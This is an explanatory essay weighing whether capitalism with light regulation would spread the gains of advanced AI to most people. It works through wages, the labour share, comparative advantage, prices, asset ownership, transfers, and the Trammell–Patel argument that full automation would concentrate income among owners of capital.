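# Would capitalism with light regulation raise living standards under advanced AI? The cases for and against

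## What the claim says and how gains reach people

Many economists, technologists and investors expect artificial intelligence to take over much of today's paid work. If it does, the economy could produce far more. A widely held view is that most people, including the poorest, would then live better as long as private firms own the technology, compete in open markets and face few special rules. Others expect the gains to go mostly to the owners of the technology, or think that markets would improve most people's lives only if governments shared the proceeds. People on all sides often use the same words to mean different things.

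### The words

Capitalism is an economic system in which private owners hold most firms and machines, and markets set most prices. The United States and Denmark both fit this definition, though Denmark's government collects a much larger share of national income in tax. Capitalist countries can therefore differ in how much of the income from firms and machines the owners keep.

Light regulation means few rules on building, selling and using AI beyond the general law that binds every firm, such as the law of contract, fraud and liability for harm. Requiring a licence for powerful AI models or banning AI diagnosis in hospitals would be heavier regulation. Taxes on AI companies' profits and monthly payments to every adult redistribute income, and a government can do a lot of that with very little regulation, or the reverse. It could let companies release any model they like, tax their profits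 heavily and send everyone a cheque, or it could license every model and cut pensions.

Regulation and distribution affect each other. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that distribution can't be treated as a later correction to what AI produces, because ownership of AI, rights over data and bargaining power already shape who gets what. This objection has some merit. The economist Anton Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, points out that the law reserves many jobs for humans. Judges and company officers must be natural persons, and many medical and legal services require a human professional. Such rules support the pay of doctors and lawyers and can keep prices high for their clients. Repealing them would be deregulation, and it would shift income from one group to another without any change in tax. Still, the policy tools can be distinguished.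 *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) separates competition policy, which can limit profits from market power, from taxation, collective bargaining, training and social protection. Someone can want competition policy and social protection without wanting a licensing regime.

People disagree about how to measure living standards, and the choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) reports that, after inflation, median family income (the income of the family in the middle) rose 7 percent between the two surveys, while mean income (the simple average) fell 6 percent. The claim is about most people, including the poorest, so neither an average nor a measure of inequality can settle whether it is true. The usual measure of inequality, the Gini coefficient,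 runs from 0 when everyone has the same to 1 when one person has everything, and it can rise while the poorest are gaining.

### Three stages of AI

Advanced AI is AI that can do much or all of the work people now do for pay. The share it can do matters greatly, and arguments about AI and wages often go wrong by applying evidence from one stage of automation to another.

At the first stage, AI is a tool that helps a person do a job faster or better. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a single firm and found that less experienced workers improved most, while the most skilled got slightly faster and their work sometimes got slightly worse. They cautioned that a result from one firm does not show what will happen to wages across an economy.

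At the second stage, AI fully automates some tasks and people do the rest. This affects wages in two opposing ways. The displacement effect is the fall in demand for workers whose tasks machines have taken over. The productivity effect is the rise in demand for workers when cheaper production makes the economy larger. Which effect is larger depends partly on the elasticity of substitution, meaning how readily firms replace one input, such as labour, with another, such as machines, when their relative prices change.

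At the third stage, AI and robots can do all the work people do. Korinek shows the break with two formulas. In the industrial economy, output is Y = A F(K, L), where A is the level of technology, K is capital such as buildings and equipment, and L is labour. Firms can build more capital but not more workers, so labour is the bottleneck and its pay rises as capital and technology grow. With full automation the formula becomes Y = A F(K, L + M), where M is machines that can do anything a worker can. Because L and M are added together, one more machine raises output as much as one more worker, and firms can keep building machines, so labour stops being scarce.

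Researchers call this last stage artificial general intelligence (AGI) or transformative AI, though definitions vary. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek describe asking economists at a September 2025 conference to assume something close to it. They borrowed Dario Amodei's image of a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning millions of systems at or beyond the level of the brightest human minds, each working 10 to 100 times faster. Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells AI, and Microsoft helps fund the research programme behind the conference. The scenario is an assumption, though these interests do not make it wrong.

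In December 2026 the strongest AI models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. Most workers use AI far less. According to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's October 2025 household survey, one worker in four had used generative AI on the job in the previous month, and workers with a graduate degree were more than four times as likely to use it as those with a high school education or less. Software seems to be well into the second stage, while much of the economy is still in the first.

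### Three versions of the claim

The strongest version of the claim is that markets alone are enough. Firms adopt AI, output grows, and jobs and falling prices carry the gains to most households even if the government redistributes nothing. A more cautious version is that markets are enough when combined with today's taxes and transfers (government payments to households, such as pensions and benefits). On this view, growth makes the existing transfers easier to fund. The third version is that markets are enough only with new ways of sharing the gains, such as a universal payment or a public stake in AI companies.

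Evidence for one version of the claim may not support another. If the incomes of the poorest rose over the past century in countries that were also building pensions and public health care, that record supports the second version but does not test the first. A person can also hold different versions for different stages of AI, trusting markets alone while AI is a tool but wanting new arrangements if it can do everything.

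The second version has a weakness specific to the later stages, because today's benefits and taxes both depend on work. Korinek notes that people receive retirement benefits after decades of employment and unemployment insurance after losing a job, and that in many countries health cover also comes through work. Governments also rely heavily on taxing wages. Agrawal and colleagues, describing a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo of the long run after AGI, conclude that traditional taxes on labour income could not function there. If pay shrinks, the need for transfers grows while the revenue for them falls.

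Korinek's own answer is a version of the third. If output rises fast enough, a small share of it could compensate everyone whose labour loses value. Some people could then gain without anyone losing, which economists call a Pareto improvement. Korinek adds that this could be politically hard, and harder still between countries, since no established institution redistributes income on a large scale from rich nations to poor ones.

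### Wages and the labour share

In February 2026 the essayist Alan Jacobs complained that people who say AI will end poverty never offer even an implausible scenario for how the money made by the big AI companies would reach the poor. Growth can reach a household in four ways: through wages, lower prices, ownership of assets, and transfers.

Wages are the main one for most people of working age. The total that workers receive follows from an identity, a statement true by definition:

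labour income = labour share × total output

The labour share is the fraction of total income that goes to workers as wages and benefits. The rest is the capital share, which goes to owners. If an economy produces 100 and its labour share is 60 percent, close to what many rich countries have recorded, workers receive 60 and owners 40. Now suppose AI raises output to 150 and the labour share falls to 45 percent. Workers receive 67.5, so they are better off, although the owners' income more than doubles to 82.5. If the labour share falls to 35 percent instead, workers receive 52.5 and are worse off than before, even though the economy is 50 percent larger. Workers break even at a labour share of 40 percent, because 40 percent of 150 is 60.

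Workers can receive a smaller share of output without becoming poorer. In Restrepo's model, the labour share approaches zero even though people keep some economic role. But if output grew a hundredfold, from 100 to 10,000, a labour share of 1 percent would still give workers 100. Whether wages fall in absolute terms depends on how fast output grows compared with how fast the labour share drops.

The identity also does not show how the workers' total is split among them. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models a transition in which wages fall for workers whom AI can replace, then settle at a constant fraction of GDP and begin to rise again. Workers whose skills complement AI gain throughout, because firms need them both to use AI and to build it. An average across both groups would hide the first group's losses during the transition.

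### Prices, ownership and transfers

Lower prices help anyone who has something to spend. They raise real wages (pay adjusted for prices) and consumer surplus (the value buyers get from a product beyond what they pay for it). If a free AI tutor is as good as an expensive human one, almost all of its value is consumer surplus, and a family with no savings can use it.

Korinek argues that relative prices are what matter, against the Silicon Valley expectation that everything will become cheap. If computing gets cheaper relative to housing, housing gets more expensive relative to computing. Korinek thinks the relative prices of things such as housing, energy and food may rise, while that of human labour may fall. Suppose a household spends $2,000 a month, half of it on rent, and the price of everything except rent halves. If rent rises by 20 percent, the same purchases cost $1,700, but if it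 rises by 60 percent, they cost $2,100. Poor households spend a larger share of their budgets on housing, energy and food than rich ones do, so falling prices elsewhere could do the least for the people who most need to benefit if the claim is to hold.

When income moves from labour to capital, people gain most directly by owning assets. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) gives the return that households earn on their assets as R = r + θ × (Π / K), where r is the return on productive capital, Π is the extra profit from automation, K is the total stock of capital, and θ is the fraction of automation profits that goes to domestic owners. If r is 5 percent, automation profits are 4 percent of the capital stock, and half of them go to domestic owners, R is 7 percent. The extra two percentage points are worth $20,000 a year to a family with $1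 million in assets and $20 a year to a family with $1,000. In the paper's own results, owners are partly insulated from automation, but exposed households with little wealth are not.

Stocks made up a record 33 percent of American household wealth at the end of 2025, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). Beren's *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025* (2026) reports that 56 percent of families owned some stock in 2025, counting funds and retirement accounts, down from 58 percent three years before. A rise in AI companies' value therefore reaches many people, as would a crash, but the holdings are very uneven. Among the 19 percent of families who held shares directly, the median holding was $30,000 and the mean $524,300, which means that a small number of very large portfolios account for most of the money. The poorer half of households held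 1.1 percent of corporate equities and mutual fund shares in early 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). Their share of workplace retirement accounts of the 401(k) type was larger but still only 5.2 percent, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements Held by the Bottom 50%* (2026).

Many households could not afford to invest. In the Federal Reserve's *Savings and Investments*, from the same household survey, 18 percent of adults said the largest emergency expense they could meet from savings was under $100. Among people not yet retired, 15 percent of those with family incomes below $25,000 had a retirement account, compared with 89 percent of those with incomes of $100,000 or more.

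Owners may also live abroad. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) models a country where foreigners own part of the AI and the income from that part leaves the country. For residents, the result is the same as if autonomous AI systems kept the money. Many of the world's poorest people live in countries that own little of the AI industry.

Transfers are the remaining channel, and the only one that can work for a person with neither a job nor assets. But many benefits depend on a work record, and some American benefits for people with low incomes limit what a recipient may own. These limits discourage saving, which makes it harder for the same households to gain through ownership.

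Gains can therefore reach a household with no savings through wages, prices and transfers. If its members also lose their work, lower prices help only as far as they have money to spend or the goods are free, so they depend almost entirely on transfers. *AI and the Economy* (2026) predicts that owners and early adopters will gain first and that many of the gains will spread more widely later. That may well be right, but a family that cannot cover a $100 expense cannot wait for the gains to spread.

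### Where the sides part

There are three positions in the dispute. The first is that markets would raise living standards unaided. The second is that the gains would go mainly to owners of capital. Trammell and Patel (2025) argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that full automation would probably make inequality grow without end, and Patel writes that they see no obvious solution. The third is that markets would raise living standards only if the gains were deliberately shared. The second and third are compatible. Korinek, for example, expects the benefits of AGI to go primarily to owners if governments leave it to the market, and therefore proposes sharing them. The second is also compatible with the first, since owners could take most of the gains while the poorest still became richer than they are now. AI companies, their investors and their employees could gain or lose money depending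 on which position governments accept.

The cases for and against differ on six points. The first is whether wages would rise or fall as machines take over work. The second is what has happened to the labour share, and whether AI would push it down further or faster. The third is how far earlier growth reached the poorest, and how much of that was due to the market. The fourth is what light regulation changes, since rules can slow useful products as well as prevent harm. The fifth is whether competition would pass AI's savings on to buyers as lower prices or let a few firms keep them as profit. The sixth is how to measure a good life, since two people who use different measures can accept the same figures and still reach opposite conclusions about whether living standards rose.

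## The case that markets would lift the poorest

Many of the most confident claims that markets would turn AI into better lives for nearly everyone come from people who invest in AI or build it. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI companies, made the case in *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023) and *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023). His colleague David George updated it in *The “AI Job Apocalypse” Is a Complete Fantasy* (2026). Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, holds a related view, as do some academic economists, including Alex Tabarrok and Tyler Cowen of George Mason University and John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution. The argument draws on textbook economics, so readers can check each step regardless of who makes it.

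### The argument step by step

When one firm finds a cheaper way to make something, rivals copy it and undercut each other, and buyers get most of the saving. Andreessen writes that "the measure of abundance is falling prices", because a lower price does the same for a buyer as a raise. He also thinks the owners of a technology have no reason to keep it for the rich. Tesla sold an expensive sports car first, then used the money to build cheaper cars for more people, which made its chief executive, Elon Musk, the richest man in the world. Companies already give chatbots away. Andreessen cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that inventors keep only about 2 percent of the value they create. In October 2025 he predicted that things that once cost $100 would sell for a penny (Burleigh, 2025, *Billionaire investor Marc Andreessen says AI destroying jobs … is a ‘fallacy’*).

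John Tamny, the editor of RealClearMarkets, concludes that the gap in wealth between rich and poor will grow while the gap in how they live shrinks. That fits phones and chatbots, which are much the same for a billionaire and a cleaner, but it fits housing poorly. Even a firm that wants the largest possible market looks for customers who can pay more than it costs to serve them, which leaves out people with no income unless the product is free.

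The second step is that competition between employers pushes pay toward the value of a worker's marginal product, the extra output from one more hour of work. Suppose a worker brings in $30 an hour and earns $20. A rival employer can offer $25 and still make a profit, and the bidding continues until pay is close to $30. If AI raises what the worker brings in to $50, pay should rise toward that amount. Andreessen concludes that technology "drives wages up, not down".

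This argument holds while AI is a tool that workers use. Once AI does the work itself, output per worker and marginal product no longer have to rise together. For example, ten people in a warehouse might ship 1,000 parcels a day, with each person adding 100. If the owner installs robots and one attendant can then oversee 10,000 parcels a day, output per worker rises a hundredfold, but a second attendant would add nothing, and the other nine people need new jobs.

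On this account, displaced workers will find new jobs because human wants have no limit. Economists call the opposite belief, that there is a fixed amount of work and machines can only take it from people, the lump-of-labour fallacy. George points out that about a third of American workers farmed in the early twentieth century and about 2 percent did in 2017, with no permanent unemployment in between. He also cites travel agents. Their industry's payroll has halved since 2000, yet average weekly earnings in it rose from 87 percent of the overall average to 99 percent, and those who left mostly found other work. The economist David Ricardo feared two centuries ago that machines would cause mass unemployment. A speaker on the Dwarkesh Podcast pointed out in June 2026 that machines did take over the jobs Ricardo was worried about, yet the share of Americans of prime working age who have a job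 is now the highest on record apart from 2000.

Unlimited wants guarantee unlimited demand for output, but they guarantee demand for human work only if people remain the cheapest or preferred way to meet some of those wants. In his 2023 essay on the a16z site, Andreessen considers the extreme case in which machines replace all existing labour. He argues that growth would be "absolutely stratospheric", prices would drop almost to zero, and entrepreneurs would found new industries that hired people and AI together. If AI then took those jobs as well, "the cycle would repeat". Prices that low would help anyone with savings or a small income, because even a small sum would buy a lot. He does not explain how people with neither would get money to buy anything.

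Profit keeps the process going. A high price attracts entrepreneurs, who produce more of the expensive good and so make it cheaper. Altman made the political version of this argument on X on 4 July 2025, writing that no society can keep raising "the floor" for long unless it lets the ceiling rise too, in a post reproduced in Attitude's *ChatGPT’s Sam Altman describes himself as ‘politically homeless’*. If investors expect the state to take their profits, they build fewer data centres and drug laboratories, and the cheap goods come later or not at all. How much less they would build depends on how strongly investment responds to taxes, which Altman's claim doesn't establish.

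The last step in the argument is that rules slow all of this. Andreessen says that inequality comes from the sectors that most resist technology, not from technology itself. He names housing, education and health care, where he thinks government intervention keeps new methods out. In a 2026 interview with the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Cochrane gave the example of taxi firms that want protection from Uber, followed by Uber drivers who want protection from Waymo's driverless cars. He asks anyone who proposes a rule to first show which market failure it would fix. He doesn't think governments always fail, and he praised their advance purchase of mRNA vaccines.

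The argument is weakest on wages. Cochrane says that India has far more jobs than the United States because it has far more people, but that its wages are very low. "If you want to worry about something, the issue is wages," he says. An economy can employ everybody and still leave them poor, so proof that AI will not cause unemployment would not show that the poorest will live well.

### Comparative advantage in numbers

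Andreessen's strongest claim about jobs is that comparative advantage, in a free market, "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology". Ricardo formalised the idea in 1817. A person has an absolute advantage in a task if they are better at it than someone else. Comparative advantage, as Noah Smith explains in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, depends on who is better at a task relative to the other things they can do. An article on Econlib, an economics site, gives the example of a master weaver who is faster than the apprentice at everything, including winding the bobbins. The master still leaves the bobbins to the apprentice, because winding them would take time away from weaving.

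Now put an AI in the master's place and suppose that it can do two kinds of work.

| One hour of | Reports | or meals | Reports given up per meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| A person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

Suppose a person can write one report or cook two meals in an hour, while an AI can write 100 reports or cook 50 meals. The AI's owner gives up two reports for each meal the AI cooks, but the person gives up only half a report. Both therefore gain if the person cooks and trades meals for reports at any rate between half a report and two reports per meal. At one report per meal, the person can cook for 25 hours and trade the 50 meals for 50 reports, which would have taken 50 hours to write. The AI can write 100 reports in one hour, leaving its owner with 50 after the trade. If the AI had spent that hour cooking, its owner would have had the 50 meals but no reports.

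A person who cooks two meals an hour therefore earns the worth of one to four reports an hour. The person gains even without being better than the AI at anything.

The upper limit comes from what the AI's owner could do instead. The AI can make two meals in 2/50 of an hour, or 0.04 AI-hours, so no owner will pay more for an hour of cooking than it costs to rent 0.04 AI-hours. If an AI-hour rents for $10, the most the person can earn is 40 cents an hour. The least is the worth of one report, 10 cents. In general, for work that both can do,

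w ≤ R × max(hᵢ / mᵢ)

where w is the hourly wage, R is the rental price of an AI-hour, hᵢ is how much of task i a person does in an hour, and mᵢ is how much the AI does. The person picks the task in which the ratio is highest. Here the ratios are 1/100 for reports and 2/50 for meals.

If people need only meals and reports, a worker who earns 40 cents an hour is no worse off than without AI. When an AI-hour costs $10 and makes 50 meals, a meal costs 20 cents and a report costs 10 cents, so an hour's wage buys two meals or four reports. Without the AI, an hour of work would have produced two meals or one report. Nobody can end up worse off in an economy with only these two goods. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* argues by the same logic that displaced workers do better if AI far outperforms them, because whatever it makes becomes so much cheaper.

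The result changes if there is a third good that the AI can't make more of. If a room costs $600 a month, someone earning 40 cents an hour would have to work 1,500 hours to pay the rent, and a month has only about 730. Ricardo's theorem guarantees that a worthwhile trade exists, but not that it pays enough to live on. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* makes a similar point in reply to the writer David Oks, arguing that the principle implies some human labour stays valuable but leaves open wages, the number of jobs and who gets the gains.

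The wage limit rises with the price of an AI-hour. If AI time were so scarce that it rented for $1,000 an hour, the same cook could earn up to $40. The argument for plentiful, well-paid work therefore depends on AI staying expensive to rent, even though its first step is that competition will make AI cheap. As AI gets cheaper, so do the things it makes, but the price of a room need not fall. A Yale paper described by Fortune (2026) reaches a similar limit by tying wages to the computing cost of reproducing a person's work. It compares the roughly 10¹⁸ operations a second of all human brains combined with the 10⁵⁴ that an economy could eventually have. On this account, human labour keeps some value but becomes a negligible share of the total.

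If buyers want a person to do a task and would accept no amount of AI time instead, then mᵢ is zero for that task and the formula puts no ceiling on the wage. The wage then depends on how much people would pay for such work and who would have the money.

### The horses

The standard objection is that the number of horses collapsed even though they must have kept a comparative advantage in something, since engines did not do everything equally well. The work left to horses no longer paid for their feed. Readers raised this objection after Maxwell Tabarrok argued that AI would not make human labour worthless. In *What About The Horses?* (2025), he replies with three reasons why people differ from horses.

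The first is that engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses, while AI is not a perfect substitute for people. By a perfect substitute he means one that replaces the same number of workers in every task, so an AI that can replace ten software engineers can also replace ten mechanics and ten piano teachers. Engines were about 100 times better than horses at everything horses did. AI is far ahead of people in some tasks and only slightly ahead, or behind, in others. He notes that even workers with more and less schooling are imperfect substitutes for one another. This is an objection to Korinek's full-automation formula, in which machines simply add to the number of workers.

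It does less for wages than it seems to. The AI in the example above is as productive as 100 people at writing reports and 25 at cooking meals, so it is an imperfect substitute by his definition, yet the cook still earns at most 40 cents. Maxwell Tabarrok acknowledges this difficulty: more AI would let people produce more, but the price of what they make could fall by more than their output rises.

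So he relies on a second difference between people and horses, which is that only people can use new technology. Food is cheap, yet farmers still make a living because a tractor lets one farmer produce so much. More machines and buildings would also raise what people produce. This reasoning holds only as long as the tractor needs a driver. A tractor that drives itself makes farmland more productive without raising what the farmer produces in an hour, and advanced AI is by definition technology that needs fewer people to operate it.

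The third difference is that people own the AI and will spend the proceeds on things that people make. Google saved its users a lot of effort, and they spent the gains in restaurants and on health care rather than on Google. Economists call part of this Baumol's cost disease: when machines make some things very cheap, more of people's spending goes to the services that machines can't speed up. The economist Alex Imas expects jobs to move into what he calls the relational sector, where customers pay for the human element. Imas found that people pay more for a product if others can't have it, and his follow-up work with Graelin Mandel showed that this premium shrank sharply when AI had helped to make the product (Fortune, 2026). According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, made a similar case against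 Trammell and Patel, arguing that people would still prefer human-made content and human company even if AI could do every job.

This is the best of the three answers because it concerns the work that escapes the wage limit. It still depends on how much of their income the owners choose to spend on other people's time, and on people having something to sell. Many of the poorest are children, or are too old or too ill to work, so a theory of wages doesn't apply to them directly.

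Maxwell Tabarrok describes two developments that would defeat his argument, though he thinks both are unlikely. In the first, AI's intelligence stalls while robotics advances quickly, producing fairly expensive robots of human ability that take many jobs without adding much to growth. In the second, AI produces some status good that people can't make and that absorbs most of everyone's income, perhaps inside virtual worlds. He also reports a more basic disagreement with Matthew Barnett and Zvi Mowshowitz, who accept that human labour would keep some value but say it could be worth less than the cost of keeping a person alive.

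### Producing for oneself

One reply to Barnett and Mowshowitz does not depend on wages. People fed, clothed and housed themselves before AI, and if the AI economy paid them very little, they could ignore it and go on working for themselves and trading with each other. The cook in the example can always make two meals an hour and eat them. On this view, AI only adds to people's options, so nobody should end up worse off than before.

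Cooking, though, takes ingredients and a kitchen, and growing food takes land. Suppose a tenant family works a plot by hand and harvests crops worth $1,000 a year. An AI-run farm could harvest crops worth $3,000 from the same plot with machines that cost $1,000 a year, so it could pay up to $2,000 in rent. The family can't pay more than $1,000, even if it keeps nothing to eat. The landlord leases to the farm, total output rises, and the family loses its means of supporting itself without anyone breaking a law or a contract. If the family owns the plot, the same change makes it richer, because it can collect up to $2,000 in rent and buy twice the food it used to grow.

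The reply therefore holds only for people who own land and materials or have a secure right to use them, and many of the poorest have neither. Like the tenant, the horse had no land of its own, so it could have lived on grass only if somebody had left it a field.

### Welfare, basic income and shorter weeks

Supporters of this view disagree about transfers, which matter because wages might not be enough. Andreessen sees no conflict between profit and "a social welfare system that protects the vulnerable", since markets produce the wealth that pays for it. But he rejects a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, because he thinks it would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state". He writes that people were meant to be useful and proud. He is therefore claiming that markets are enough when combined with something like today's welfare state.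 This assumes that most people can earn a decent wage and only a minority will need help. If the wage limit in the example held for most workers, "the vulnerable" would be most of the population, and a welfare system that covered them would differ from a basic income mainly in how it was administered.

Altman goes further in favour of sharing wealth. His X post declaring his belief in "techno-capitalism" was partly a response to Zohran Mamdani, then a candidate for mayor of New York, who had said there should be no billionaires (Fortune, 2025). Altman wants to let people make a lot of money and then "find ways to widely distribute wealth", and he adds that neither works without the other. He does not say how to distribute it in the post. In an earlier essay, *Three Observations*, he had suggested that AI might be like the transistor, whose benefits spread through the whole economy until people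 stopped thinking about the companies that made it. If AI's benefits spread that way by themselves, there would be less need to distribute wealth.

Alex Tabarrok treats distribution as the main issue. In Marginal Revolution's *AI, Unemployment and Work* (2026), he points out that 40 percent unemployment and a three-day week mean roughly the same number of working hours, though most people would call the first a catastrophe and the second wonderful. For 100 workers on a 40-hour week, either one cuts total hours from 4,000 to 2,400. At $30 an hour, total pay is $72,000 a week in both cases. With unemployment, 60 people get $1,200 each and 40 get nothing, while with short weeks all 100 get $720. Those who keep their jobs therefore gain from the short week only if hourly pay also rises, and it would have to reach $50 to restore the old $1,200.

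He has a precedent in the United States, where annual working hours have fallen from nearly 3,000 in 1870 to about 1,800 without a matching rise in unemployment. Work took up about 30 percent of a person's life then and takes up about 10 percent now. Part of that drop comes from longer retirement, much of it paid for by public pensions, so markets alone did not produce it. His own proposal also relies on governments, which could declare an AI dividend and create more holidays.

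Employers have not started giving workers back the time that AI saves. *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says* (Lichtenberg, 2026), an interview with Tabarrok, quotes a technology executive who had cut eight hours of work to two and used the difference to get "20 hours of work". Tabarrok expects a bumpy transition, though a slower one than pessimists fear. Cowen also expects people to struggle more with adjusting than with mass unemployment, according to *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Elon Musk, who has his own AI companies, predicts "universal high income" and no poverty, so that nobody will need to save. *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, quotes this prediction to dispute it. Not saving would be a mistake for a household that might one day depend on what it owns.

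## The case that the gains would go to owners of capital

People who expect owners of capital to take most of the gains from AI make two kinds of argument. The first, which the economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel set out in December 2025, is about a future in which machines can do all the work. The second is about the present, when firms still need most of their workers but decide which jobs to automate and where to invest.

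### Why more machines have raised wages

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that without strong redistribution, inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next until a shock such as a large war interrupts it, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns on their savings. Trammell and Patel accept both facts but deny that they made inequality spiral in the past, because production needed both machines and workers. A third hammer adds little for a worker with two hands, so as owners accumulate hammers, each hammer earns them less and each worker becomes more valuable.

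They compare this to a desert where a few people own all the oases. An owner who digs one more well gets richer, but if every owner does, the price of water drops so far that the owners together earn less than before and everyone else gets cheap water.

As capital accumulates, the owners' share of income rises if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. In the table, output starts at 100, of which owners get 40, and the capital stock then grows tenfold while technology and the number of workers stay the same.

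| | Output | Owners get | Workers get | Owners' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Ten times the capital, elasticity 0.5 | 156 | 10 | 146 | 6% |
| Ten times the capital, elasticity 2 | 348 | 236 | 112 | 68% |

The figures come from a formula that economists often use for this purpose:

owners' share / workers' share = (40 / 60) × g^((σ − 1) / σ)

g is the factor by which capital per worker has grown, and σ is the elasticity. When σ is 2, the exponent is one half, so a tenfold rise in capital per worker multiplies the starting ratio by about 3.2. Workers earn more than at the start in both cases. In the last row, their pay nearly doubles even though their share of output falls from 60 to 32 percent.

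Trammell and Patel have good evidence that the elasticity has been low. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. They add that if it did, machines would already be building more machines with little help, and growth would have sped up. The richest economies have instead grown at a roughly steady pace for centuries.

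### When machines no longer need workers

Trammell and Patel define full automation as having plentiful machines that can make every good and service, or a close substitute for it. People might still work, perhaps for very high wages. But a new robot would no longer need another worker, so owners could keep adding robots without lowering the return on each one. The elasticity would rise above 1, and the owners' share would head toward 100 percent. In the formula above, with an elasticity of 2, their share of income would reach 99.9 percent if capital grew a millionfold.

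The argument holds only if machines replace people nearly everywhere. If AI made the economy far more productive but some important goods still required human work, Trammell and Patel would expect demand for that work to soar, and the labour share could rise.

Trammell has since qualified the claim. In June 2026, in Patel's *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, he called the effect of full automation on the overall capital share ambiguous. In a world where people want human ballerinas and machines make everything else, most spending would move to the ballerinas if buyers tired of machine-made goods faster than the supply of those goods grew. Trammell still expects the capital share to rise, because people keep inventing new things to buy. A Mongolian economist of the distant past might have predicted that once people had enough horses, yogurt and yurts, they would spend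 the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people found other things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending.

He also argues that some people always want more capital. They save the most, so in the long run they own most of the wealth, and what they want to buy determines where income goes. The evidence from computing is mixed. The number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillionfold while the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen, which suggests that buyers are running out of uses for it. Yet Patel pointed out in the same conversation that the H100, an AI chip, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though better chips had come out since.

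### Who owns the machines

If nearly all income came from capital, incomes would be about as unequal as ownership. Trammell and Patel put the American Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About 25 percent of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If everyone held the same mix of assets, full automation would raise the Gini coefficient for income to about 0.75.

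They expect it to go higher because poorer families own the wrong assets. The poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house does nothing to help build or run AI. Little of its price is for the land. The median American house costs as much as 400 acres of pasture in Montana, and much of what a city buyer pays for is being near other people, which matters less for earning a living if nobody needs to live near a job.

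Shares in public companies should do better, and rich people own most of them. The wealthiest 1 percent of Americans hold 54 percent of these shares, and the next 9 percent hold 39 percent. The full breakdown by wealth group gives a Gini coefficient of 0.9. That calculation ignores inequality within each group, so the true figure is probably higher.

Fast-growing young firms may do better still, and most people cannot invest in them. Private firms held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent now. Trammell and Patel attribute the rise to the growing importance of technology that outsiders find hard to value and that a firm cannot describe without giving it away. In December 2025 they gave the example of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which the sultan of Oman could invest in directly but an American with a workplace retirement account could not. They concede that AI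 could reverse the trend by making such firms easier to value or by pooling small savings cheaply.

Even without full automation, any shift of income from wages to profits favours the richest tenth, because they hold 93 percent of public shares.

### How fortunes pull apart

Trammell and Patel think the Gini coefficient for income would settle at a level such as 0.95 after full automation if everyone paid the same tax rate, saved the same fraction of their income, earned the same return and suffered no sudden losses. The highest ever recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. In practice the rich save more and earn more on their savings, so Trammell and Patel think inequality would keep growing.

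Without wages, a family's fortune grows each year by its rate of return multiplied by the fraction of that return the family saves. A family with $10 million that earns 10 percent a year and saves 80 percent of it would see its fortune grow by 8 percent a year, to $469 million after 50 years. A family with $1 million that earns 8 percent and saves half would see its fortune grow by 4 percent a year, to $7.1 million. The richer family would then have 66 times as much as the other, up from ten times, and a family that began with nothing would still have nothing. The family that began with $1 million would be seven times richer than it was, and its yearly spending would have risen from $40,000 to about $285,000.

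Until now, such gaps have been limited because accumulating capital lowered its returns and raised wages, and because new entrepreneurs overtook old fortunes. Trammell and Patel think both would stop, because the entrepreneurs would be AI systems that heirs own and pass on. A family that squandered its money could never earn it back. They also expect poor countries to stop catching up with rich ones, and see a global tax on capital as almost the only remedy.

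All of this concerns relative positions and does not establish that the poorest would have less than they have now. The paper's definition of full automation also allows for high wages. But the evidence does show that the quarter of Americans who own nothing would be exposed if wages were low.

### How high the owners' share could go

The economist Brian Albrecht finds it plausible that AI will make machines a better substitute for workers and so raise the owners' share of income. But he points out in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that this share could rise from, say, 30 percent to 70 and stop there. He sees only two ways for the labour share to fall to zero.

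If machines are a perfect substitute for people, the elasticity of substitution between them is infinite, not just above 1. People would then have no comparative advantage in any task, and Albrecht concludes that their labour would be worthless. In Korinek's full-automation formula, a worker instead earns what it costs to use a machine that does the same job. That pay need not be zero, but workers' share of income still shrinks as the number of machines grows.

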